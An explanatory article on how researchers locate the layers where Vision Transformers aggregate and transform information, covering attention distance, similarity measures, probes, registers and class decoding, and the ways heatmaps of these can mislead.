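# Key layers and information paths in Vision Transformers: how they are found and what heatmaps of them show

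## How an image becomes a prediction in a Vision Transformer

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and exchanging information between them over a series of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT by applying the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A trained ViT outputs a class but not the reason for it. To find the reason, researchers look for the layers where the decisive information comes together or changes form, and they draw heatmaps of the routes it seems to take.

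The practical motive for looking inside a model is that it can be right for a bad reason. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed the squares of an image one at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. In some photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, the largest falls came from a watermark. In some mammograms they came from chest fat outside the breast. They also compared three models with the same architecture. For each image, they divided the largest fall outside the box drawn around the object by the largest fall inside it. A higher ratio suggests more reliance on the background, but the measure is rough because badly drawn boxes and very small objects also raise it. Over images that all three models classified correctly, the ratio averaged 0.64 for a model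 trained on labels. For the two models first trained without labels, it averaged 0.35 with the DINO method and 0.68 with MAE. The architecture alone therefore does not determine what a model relies on, and one has to examine the trained model.

### From pixels to class scores

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the model ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 for the side of a square in pixels. The photograph yields 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 image patches. Each holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned matrix $E$ turns them into a vector that also happens to have 768 numbers. The model adds a learned vector $p_i$ for the position. The result is the first token of image patch $i$:

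$$z_0^i = x_i E + p_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 196$$

One more token, the class token (CLS), does not correspond to any patch of the image. It starts as $z_0^0 = c + p_0$, where $c$ is a learned vector, so its starting value is the same for every image. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each made of an attention step and an MLP step.

The attention step runs 12 attention heads in parallel. Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ of 64 numbers each. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

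$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m=0}^{196} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

The weights that one token gives out are positive and sum to 1. With 144 heads in the whole model, a single photograph produces 144 tables of 197 by 197 weights, about 5.6 million numbers. Each head $h$ takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back to 768 numbers with an output matrix $W_O^h$. The attention step adds up the results:

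$$a^i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j=0}^{196} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W_O^h$$

The MLP is a small network that widens a token to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth non-linear function called GELU, and narrows it to 768 again:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

Neither step replaces the token. Skip connections carry the old vector past each step, and the model adds the step's output to it. For layer $\ell$:

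$$u_\ell^i = z_{\ell-1}^i + a_\ell^i, \qquad z_\ell^i = u_\ell^i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u_\ell^i))$$

LN, layer normalisation, rescales the numbers within one token to a standard mean and spread. The model applies it before the attention step too. After layer 12 a linear classifier turns the class token, and only the class token, into logits, one score for each class:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}(z_{12}^0)\, W + b$$

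Writing $m_\ell^0$ for the MLP's output at the class token, the vector that goes into this classifier is a plain sum of 25 terms:

$$z_{12}^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \left( a_\ell^0 + m_\ell^0 \right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small language models, calls this running sum the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel in which what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it.

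Two facts follow from the formulas alone. The starting term $z_0^0$ is the same for every image, so all the information in the class token that distinguishes a zebra from a bus came in through attention. After the attention step of layer 12, the patch tokens can no longer affect the logits.

### Aggregation and transformation

In the formulas above, the index $j$ of another token appears only in the attention step, so only attention moves information between tokens. Layer normalisation, the MLP and the skip connection all work on token $i$ alone. A layer *aggregates* information when it adds to a token something computed from other tokens, and *transforms* information when it applies a function to a single token's vector.

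Attention both aggregates information across tokens and transforms it, while the MLP only transforms it. Elhage and colleagues separate a head into the attention weights, which determine where information comes from, and the product of the value and output matrices, which determines what the head extracts and in what form it arrives. In ViT-B/16, that product passes on at most 64 independent directions out of 768. Attention weights don't measure what the head extracts, so a token can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. A head that puts all its weight on the token's own position aggregates nothing from other tokens.

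Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a small ViT with and without attention on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 78.2% with attention and 69.2% without, so the exchange of information between tokens added 9 percentage points on this task. Without attention, the model processed each image patch separately and averaged the resulting tokens at the end. It reached 69.2% even though the patches of a single photograph often favoured more than 50 different classes between them. The same comparison would not work in a model that classifies from a class token, because without attention that token would receive nothing from the image.

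The architecture sets almost no limit on when aggregation happens. *InfoFlow* (2026) defines, for each token at each layer, the set of input positions whose information it can still hold. One attention head can expand that set to the entire input in one step, so in principle every token in ViT-B/16 could hold something about the whole photograph after layer 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention weights reach in trained models. Some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of the image, others attended mostly to nearby patches, and the average distance grew with depth. The layer where aggregation happens therefore has to be measured in each trained model.

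### Why a single path is hard to pick out

A path is a chain of tokens or components along which information can reach the prediction. Each skip connection doubles the number of paths, because information can either go through the block or skip it. Three blocks with a skip connection around each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) showed this for convolutional networks, the older design for vision.

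Counting each attention head separately increases the number of paths. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) defines a path as a choice, at each layer, of one of the $H$ heads or the skip connection. This gives $(H+1)^L$ paths over $L$ layers. Two layers with two heads each have nine paths: one that skips both layers, four that use one head, and four that use two. ViT-B has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion.

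This count includes the heads but not the tokens that the information passes through. A heatmap of the image depends on those tokens, so the next example keeps the same two layers and two heads but has only three tokens: image patch A, image patch B and the class token. Information from A has to end up in the class token. In each layer, it can stay in the same token in three ways (through either head or the skip connection) and move to a given other token in two (through either head).

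| Where the information is after layer 1 | Ways through layer 1 | Ways through layer 2 | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in A | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| In the class token | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| In B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In a toy model, one image patch has 16 paths to the final class token. With $n$ tokens, $H$ attention heads per layer and $L$ layers, the number of paths from each patch is $((Hn+1)^L - 1)/n$, or roughly $1.6 \times 10^{38}$ for ViT-B/16.

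Another difficulty is that most of these paths may have little effect on the prediction, so a path's existence is weak evidence that it does anything. Dong and colleagues isolated paths in small transformers trained on three toy tasks, none of them with images. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, while long paths did little better than guessing. Yet long paths are by far the most common. In ViT-B, the average path passes through about 11 heads. When Veit and colleagues deleted one block from a trained 110-layer network, half of all paths disappeared, but for most blocks accuracy hardly changed.

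Paths also interact. The counts above leave out the MLPs, and because an MLP is non-linear, its output for two contributions together differs from the sum of its outputs for each. The effect of one path therefore depends on what else has arrived at the same token. The attention weights depend on the tokens too, so information can change which tokens a later head takes its input from without being part of what that head moves. Any method that reports a single path has to simplify, and methods do this in different ways. Some also use different units. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) defines a path as a chain of single neurons from input to output, chosen for its influence on the prediction.

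### Three kinds of heatmap

The word "heatmap" covers pictures with quite different axes.

A heatmap over the image has one number for each image patch. For methods applied at the final layer, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes dropping the class token, arranging the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and stretching the grid over the photograph. What the number measures depends on the method. Kang and colleagues plot the fall in confidence when the token is missing, $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$. Murphy plots how much information the attention heads transmit to each image patch. Attention rollout computes its numbers by multiplying attention weights across layers.

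In late layers, a cell of such a map may not reflect the content of the photograph at that spot, because a token keeps its position in the grid while its content changes. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, the tokens that scored highest against the class token lay mostly in the background. Blanking those patches in the photograph, even more than half of all patches, did not reduce accuracy and in one setting raised it by 1.2%. A viewer who read the map literally would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the background. The paper's explanation is that information about the object had spread into the background tokens.

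A heatmap *over layers and tokens* has the 12 layers along one axis and the tokens, or groups of them such as "object", "background" and "class token", along the other. Unlike the image map, it can show at which layer something happens.

A heatmap *over connections* colours the links between attention heads and MLPs. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) draw ViT-B as a graph of such links. They argue that scoring components one by one shows which are important but not how information flows between them. The number of possible links grows with $L^2H^2$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. For ViT-B this is on the order of 20,000, far fewer than the number of paths. However, a link between two heads does not show where in the image the information came from.

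### Three senses in which a layer can matter

Whatever its axes, a heatmap can show one of three properties of a layer. The layer may *contain* the information, so that an outside observer could read it from the tokens. It may *pass the information on* to later layers. Or the model may *use* the information in that layer for its decision, so that changing it would change the answer.

The usual way to test whether a layer contains information about a property is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from that layer's tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that even an accurate probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

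Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the parts of a ViT that contain information can differ from the parts that use it. They trained a ViT to count black shapes on an empty grid and used probes to find where the count was readable. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one image into a run on another, to find where a change would alter the answer.

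| Tokens and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, around 90% | No |
| Class token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The class token contains the count several layers before that copy of the count affects the prediction. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still bringing in new signals from the object tokens at that stage, so a transplanted value is lost. The object tokens stop affecting the prediction a few layers before the end, which is an empirical finding because the architecture guarantees this only after the last attention step. The evidence comes from one trained model and 20 pairs of artificial images. This is enough to show that containing the count and affecting the prediction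 can occur separately, but too little to say how often they do in photographs.

Researchers most easily take for granted that a layer's information is passed on, because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found that probes could read the distance of objects from the camera in a ViT's representations. Removing a single direction out of 768 raised the error of the distance estimates by 165%, while removing other directions raised it by less than 1%. But when the experimenters transplanted the distance information at one layer, the effect faded in later layers. The model partly recomputed the distance at each layer, so a map showing the same information in several consecutive layers would not have shown that one layer passed it to the next.

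## Measuring where tokens mix and where they change

The simplest way to find the layers where a trained ViT aggregates or transforms information is to run photographs through it and examine the attention weights and tokens, without altering the model. Attention distance measures how far across the image an attention head gathers information. The norm ratio, cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how much the tokens change from layer to layer, and can give conflicting results.

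### Attention distance

Let $r_i$ be the position of image patch $i$ in pixels. The attention distance of head $h$ is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention weights:

$$d_h = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196} A^h_{ij}\,\lVert r_i - r_j \rVert$$

A higher value means that the head collects from patches farther away. It does not mean that the head has picked out anything in particular, because a head that spread its weight evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph would score about 117 pixels.

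Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this distance over 5,000 images. Like Dosovitskiy and colleagues, they found that some heads in the lowest layers attended locally and others attended over long distances. In the highest layers, every head attended across the image. The large models ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had local heads in their lowest layers after training on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. After training on ImageNet alone, they did not learn to attend locally in those layers, and they classified images much less accurately.

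### Norm ratio

The norm ratio compares the length of a token with the length of what a layer adds to it. If $z$ is the token that the skip connection carries and $f(z)$ is the output of the attention step or the MLP, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

At a ratio of 5, the addition is one fifth as long as the token and can turn the token's direction by at most 11.5 degrees. The addition is longer than the old token when the ratio is below 1.

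In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues found that the class token had high ratios in the first half of the network and low ones in the second, while the patch tokens showed the opposite pattern. The patch tokens therefore changed mostly in early layers, and the class token changed mostly in late ones, where it collected most of its information.

What the patch tokens represent also depends on whether the classifier uses a class token or the average of the patch tokens. Raghu and colleagues found that with a class token, the last layer's patch tokens still resembled their own squares of the image. With averaging, the resemblance was much weaker, and classifying from a single patch token worked about as well as classifying from the average of all of them.

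The ratio ignores direction. An addition parallel to the token only makes it longer, and the next layer normalisation largely undoes that.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity measures direction and ignores length:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Researchers use it to compare two tokens in one layer, or one token before and after a step.

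A few of a token's values can dominate a measure of its similarity to other tokens. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the longest token of a very large ViT across different photographs and found an average similarity of 0.9989. A handful of extreme values produced nearly all of that similarity, so it doesn't show that the token holds the same information for every image. Layer normalisation shrinks those values before attention uses the token.

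Where similarity is measured matters for the same reason. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) tracked the similarity between the class token and the patch tokens in DINOv2, the successor to DINO. The attention step raised it markedly, while the layer normalisation before attention cut it to around zero. Measuring only the unnormalised tokens would therefore make the two kinds seem more alike than they are when attention compares them.

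CKA compares whole layers. Let $X$ hold one row for each of $n$ images, with the values from one layer, and let $Y$ hold the same images at another layer. After subtracting the mean of each column, the product $XX^\top$ is an $n$ by $n$ table of how alike each pair of images is at the first layer. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

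A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the images in the same way, up to rotation and scale, while a value near 0 means that the arrangements have almost nothing in common. Raghu and colleagues found high CKA between the lower and higher layers of ViTs, whereas the layers of convolutional networks fell into distinct stages. To test whether skip connections were responsible, they trained ViTs with the skip connections removed from one layer. The layers before it then had little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the connections were removed from a middle layer.

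CKA can stay high even when a layer makes an important change. If a layer separates two dog breeds but leaves the other 998 classes where they were, most of the pairwise similarities that CKA compares hardly change.

### A three-phase account and its boundaries

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) divides the depth of a ViT into three phases. The study covers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, with 12 layers each, and ViT-L/16, with 24. Its main measure is centred similarity, the average cosine similarity between the patch tokens of one image after subtracting their mean. Similarity drops as the model adds the position vectors (the "cliff"), stays low for a long stretch (the "plateau"), and rises again in the last three or four layers (the "climb").

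There is some experimental evidence that the cliff in similarity is useful. When Krishna Kumar rescaled the position vectors, accuracy was near chance without them and highest near their trained strength. But a model's other weights have adapted to that strength, so we would expect accuracy to peak there whether or not the cliff is useful.

The boundaries of the other two phases don't hold up. The study gives plateau lengths of 6 layers for ViT-S, 12 for ViT-B and 14 for ViT-L. A plateau of 12 layers in a 12-layer model leaves no room for a climb, and the study's own figures contain none for centred similarity:

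| After layer | ViT-S, raw | ViT-S, centred | ViT-B, raw | ViT-B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.001 | 0.489 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.251 | −0.004 | 0.245 | −0.003 |
| 7 | 0.242 | 0.084 | 0.238 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 0.254 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.410 | 0.012 | 0.462 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.517 | 0.012 | 0.686 | 0.005 |

Centred similarity rises towards the end only in ViT-L, where it starts rising around the middle of the network. In ViT-S it peaks at layer 7 and then falls. The plateau lengths depend on what counts as "near-zero". Any cut-off between 0.040 and 0.055 reproduces the lengths of 6, 12 and 14 layers, but a cut-off of 0.01 gives 6, 6 and 12, exactly half the layers in each model.

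Raw similarity, computed without the subtraction, does rise late in all three models. This suggests that the patch tokens of an image gain a shared component, which centring removes. Consistent with this, *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in DINOv2 the updates to different patch tokens increasingly point in a common direction with depth.

Centring also largely determines the plateau values. Centred tokens add up to zero, so if all 196 have the same length, their average pairwise similarity must be $-1/195$, about −0.005, whatever they contain. The plateau values of −0.004 are close to this minimum and so are weak evidence of diverse processing. Clearly positive values, like the 0.084 in ViT-S, require tokens of unequal length, and a few very long tokens would be enough to produce them.

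Other measures give different boundaries. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the values within each token are distributed, and also measured how large those values are on average. In CaiT-S24, a 24-layer ViT variant, both measures fell until about layers 8 to 9 and then rose, which gives two phases. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (the 2026 study of a model that applies one layer repeatedly) found that the class token's attention landed on the object most reliably around the middle of the steps, while accuracy kept rising after that. The weights were the same at every step, so distinct stages don't require layers with different weights.

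### The Information Scrambling Index

Krishna Kumar also proposes a measure of how far the content of an image patch has spread into other tokens. The calculation for a layer $\ell$ has four steps:

1. Train a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch's starting vector, before the position vector, from that patch's own token at layer $\ell$.
2. Train a second decoder that can also combine the tokens of all patches, using a learned 196 by 196 matrix $M$: $\hat{z}_0 = M(T_\ell F^\top)$. Here $T_\ell$ holds the patch tokens and $F$ is a learned matrix that maps each of them back.
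3. Convert each decoder's mean squared error (MSE) into a score, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that outputs only zeros:

$$\mathrm{InfoX} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{perfect}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{zeros}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

4. Subtract the first decoder's score from the second's.

After layer 9 of ViT-B, the scores are 0.104 and 0.112, so the index is 0.008. From layer 3 on, ViT-B's index stays between 0.004 and 0.009, which Krishna Kumar interprets as controlled mixing. Krishna Kumar calls the drop to −0.001 in ViT-S a collapse of communication and the rise to 0.031 in ViT-L over-communication.

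The index doesn't fully support these labels. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the second decoder is the same as the first, so a negative value points to imperfect training of the decoders, not harmful mixing in the ViT. A positive value doesn't prove mixing either, because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike, so a neighbour's token can help even without mixing. ViT-B's highest value, 0.026, comes after layer 1. Because $M$ is the same for every photograph, the decoder can't account for attention that varies with the image.

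The link to performance is also weak. The study rates ViT-L as worse than ViT-B because ViT-L's class averages are less evenly spaced in the last layer, but a linear probe on the class token was slightly more accurate in ViT-L (85.5%) than in ViT-B (84.2%).

### Does the class token lose its role?

In ViT-B, the class token's centrality falls from 0.502 in the first layer to 0.004 in the last. To compute centrality, Krishna Kumar averages the attention weights over heads, which gives a table $P$ whose rows sum to 1. If a walker moves from token $i$ to token $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, the long-run share of time it spends at each token is given by the vector $\pi$ that satisfies $\pi = \pi P$. Centrality is the class token's share, $\pi_0$. An even split among 197 tokens would give each about 0.005, so the class token starts with about half of the walker's time and ends with roughly an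 even share.

Krishna Kumar concludes that the trained model largely bypasses the class token and relies on consensus among the patch tokens. Centrality measures how much the other tokens use the class token, because the walker reaches it when they assign weight to it. The information that the class token receives depends instead on the weights it assigns, which sum to 1 in every layer. The centrality result therefore does not necessarily contradict Raghu and colleagues' finding that the class token changes most in the late layers.

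The study's own probes fit this reading. Probe accuracy on the class token rose from 48.9% after layer 8 to 84.2% after layer 12, while centrality in those four layers was never above 0.007. The two accounts are compatible because, late in the network, the class token receives a great deal from the patch tokens and passes little back. A ViT-B/16 that classifies from the class token also can't bypass it, since the prediction is computed from that token.

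### How much exchange a task needs

All the measures so far describe a model after training, and none of them puts a value on the information that moves. Murphy, whose comparison of ViTs with and without attention appeared above, also trained the models in between. Each attention head had to send its output through a noisy channel before adding it to a token. An encoder turned the output $\Delta$ into a bell-shaped distribution $q(z \mid \Delta)$, the model drew a random $z$ from it, and a decoder turned $z$ back into an update. Training minimised

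$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is an upper bound on the information that gets through a head, and it is zero when the head sends the same noise whatever its input. The factor $\beta$ sets how much each nat of that information adds to the loss (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

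With only about one nat of information for every ten patches, or some 28 bits for a whole photograph, accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points above the 69.2% of the model without attention. At about one nat per patch, it rose by roughly 2 more points. Over much of the range, accuracy increased linearly with the logarithm of the information, so each further point required several times as much information as the one before.

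At the highest penalty, $\beta = 10$, only one of the 36 heads, in the last layer, sent any information. It seemed to mark patches that recur elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy pasted 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into other places, and the head's message shifted further each time. All three training runs produced a head with this behaviour.

The experiment measures how much information tokens must exchange for this task, because training discouraged the models from sending more than they needed. An ordinary ViT isn't trained this way and may move far more information than it needs. The measured amounts also apply to a small model that distinguishes 100 classes and averages the patch tokens. Telling a collie from a sheepdog among 1,000 classes, or counting objects, could require much more exchange.

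### High-norm tokens and registers

All these measures become harder to interpret when some tokens no longer describe their own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. At the output, most of its patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and lay on patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

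Linear probes suggested that these high-norm tokens held less local information and more global information than ordinary tokens. A probe correctly predicted an ordinary token's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a probe predicted the aircraft model with 17.1% accuracy from one ordinary token and 79.1% from one high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

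In an attention map, such a token appears as a bright spot on empty sky or wall, because the class token gives it a large weight. The spot makes the rest of the map look dark, and readers can wrongly conclude that the model relies on that area.

Darcet and colleagues trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and that the model discards at the end. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, and they used four. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one benchmark, a method that uses the model's features to find objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4%, though adding registers made its results slightly worse for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv3 adopted registers after a comparison with two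 alternatives.

In a replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account. They confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's maps, but they also found high-norm tokens in some small models. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots in the attention map where no token had an unusual norm, so a bright spot does not prove that a token has a high norm. The cause of the artefacts is also disputed. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* attributes them to training on whole-image labels, which lets a model use background patches as a shortcut for representing the object.

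*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on how the long tokens arise. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the long tokens appeared after one MLP, and fewer than ten of its neurons were strongly active at them. The researchers could move the long tokens to any position by changing where such neurons were active. When they added one blank token to the trained model and moved the activity there, the maps became clean without retraining, and accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered accuracy by about 20%.

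So the model needs these tokens somewhere, but their position in the image doesn't matter. It is less clear that the model needs the global information stored in them. Jiang and colleagues report that a bias term in the attention step can serve the same function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the long tokens as fairly constant across images and as stabilising the attention weights. A probe can recover the image's class from such a token even if the model mainly uses the token to absorb surplus attention.

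Clean maps brought a new problem. With registers, the class token's input from the last attention step has two parts:

$$a^0 = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_{0j} v_j}_{\text{visible in the map}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} A_{0j} v_j}_{\text{not visible}}$$

Lappe and Giese recomputed the output with only one part at a time. As measured by CKA, the patches alone gave nearly the same result as the full computation in the small and base versions of DINOv2, but not in the large and giant versions. For one photograph, the cosine similarity between the patches' part and the full output was −0.009, so the clean map showed a part of the computation that bore almost no resemblance to the result.

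The giant model *without* registers has a similar gap. Its class token is nearly finished before the last layer, and the skip connection carries most of it through, so the last attention map shows only a small correction to the token. Raghu and colleagues saw the class token of ViT-B/16 change in late layers, but that change does not extend to the final layer of this much larger model.

### Large changes that leave the answer alone

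A token's length is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) removed the five most active features from register tokens and from the longest patch tokens at layer 8 of small DINOv2 models. The similarity of the model's representations to the originals fell by 48% for the registers and by 0.3% for the long patch tokens. This comparison is weak because removing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect, and because Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2 model. The experiment measured changes in representations and attention maps, which can change without changing the predicted class.

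The final classifier explains why. Write $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the columns of its matrix $W$ that belong to classes $a$ and $b$. If a layer's contribution shifts the normalised class token by $\delta$, the gap between the two logits changes by

$$\delta \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

Only the part of $\delta$ along one direction in the 768-dimensional space affects the choice between zebra and horse, so even a long shift has no effect if it is at right angles to that direction. A short shift along it can reverse the answer. The norm ratio, cosine similarity and CKA do not measure the shift along that direction separately.

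In ViT-B, the raw similarity of patch tokens rises from 0.462 to 0.686 between layers 11 and 12, the largest rise in any layer after the first. Nothing layer 12 does to the patch tokens can reach the classifier, even though this rise would look decisive on a heatmap over layers.

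## Reading the predicted class from intermediate layers

Measuring how much a token changes does not show which class it comes to favour, so researchers read the class from intermediate tokens. They either train a linear probe on the tokens of one layer or apply the model's own final classifier to them. The second method is called patch decoding when the tokens belong to image patches. Both methods show what information can be read from a layer, but the model does not always use that information there, as Huang and Chang found in their counting experiment.

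### A new classifier or the model's own

To probe layer $\ell$, researchers keep the ViT's weights fixed, run labelled images through it and store one vector $x_\ell$ per image, usually the class token or the average of the patch tokens. They then fit a matrix $V_\ell$ and a vector $c_\ell$ so that

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x_\ell V_\ell + c_\ell)$$

predicts the labels, and measure the accuracy on new images. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy over depth. For a heatmap over the image, they train probes on single patch tokens and colour each patch by its score for a chosen class.

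Patch decoding needs no training. It takes $W$ and $b$ from the model's last step and applies them to token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$s_\ell^i = \mathrm{LN}(z_\ell^i)\, W + b$$

This gives a full set of logits for one token, as if the network ended at that layer. The zebra logits of all 196 patch tokens form a heatmap. The same calculation on the class token at each layer gives a curve.

Probes and patch decoding can disagree. Suppose a middle layer separates zebras from horses perfectly, but along a direction at right angles to $w_{\text{zebra}} - w_{\text{horse}}$. A probe would find the separation, but it would have no effect on the difference between the zebra and horse scores from the model's own classifier. A low score in patch decoding therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. Later layers may still turn it into the form the classifier needs. Probes also work for any property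 that researchers can label, whereas patch decoding is limited to the classes the model was built to predict.

The idea of reusing the output matrix comes from work on language models, where a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the "logit lens", according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the answer that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked answer.

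### What the curves depend on

The layer where a probe is most accurate varies with the test images, so it should not be taken as the layer where the model determines the class. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed the class token of a ViT with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets. When they first fine-tuned the model on a dataset (continued its training there), accuracy was highest at the end of the network. Without fine-tuning, accuracy at the last layers dropped the more the images differed from the original training data, and probes on intermediate layers became more accurate than those on the last layers.

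A probe's accuracy also depends on which part of a layer it reads. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 probes on averaged patch tokens, using 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The most accurate probe read the values inside the MLP, just after its non-linear function, in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. It read a layer's final output, the usual choice, in 5.9%. In a DINOv2 model with about 300 million parameters, the best location beat the last layer's output by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 8.4 points on the drawings of Quickdraw. These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers picked each best location by its test accuracy. A probe inside the MLP also has more numbers to work with than one that reads a layer's output.

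Such a curve shows where the labels of one dataset are easiest to separate. The model may never have had to predict those labels.

Decoding the class token with the model's own classifier comes closer to the model's prediction. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, did this at every layer of ViT-B/16, before and after fine-tuning it on blurred photographs. The strongest fine-tuning raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. In the middle to late layers, the fine-tuned model gave the correct class a higher probability than the original model did, and the correct class became the most probable at an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may arise in those layers, but leave this for further work. Another possibility is that fine-tuning only brought the intermediate class tokens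 closer to the form the classifier was trained on, without making the information available any earlier.

### When patch tokens come to favour the class

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, introduced class decoding for the patch tokens of ViTs. They multiplied the tokens of every layer by the model's class matrix and checked where the correct class came in the ranking. If $k$ classes have a higher logit than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes, the class identifiability score is

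$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

A token that ranks the correct class tenth out of 1,000 scores 0.991, so the average score can be high even when many classes rank above the correct one. A stricter measure, the identifiability rate, is the share of patch tokens that rank the correct class first.

The average score rose with depth in all seven models, for both the class token and the patch tokens. In the last layer, the identifiability rate, meaning the share of patch tokens for which the correct class ranked first, was 60.7% for ViT-B/32, 67.0% for ViT-B/16 and 72.6% for ViT-L/16, although these tokens can no longer affect the logits.

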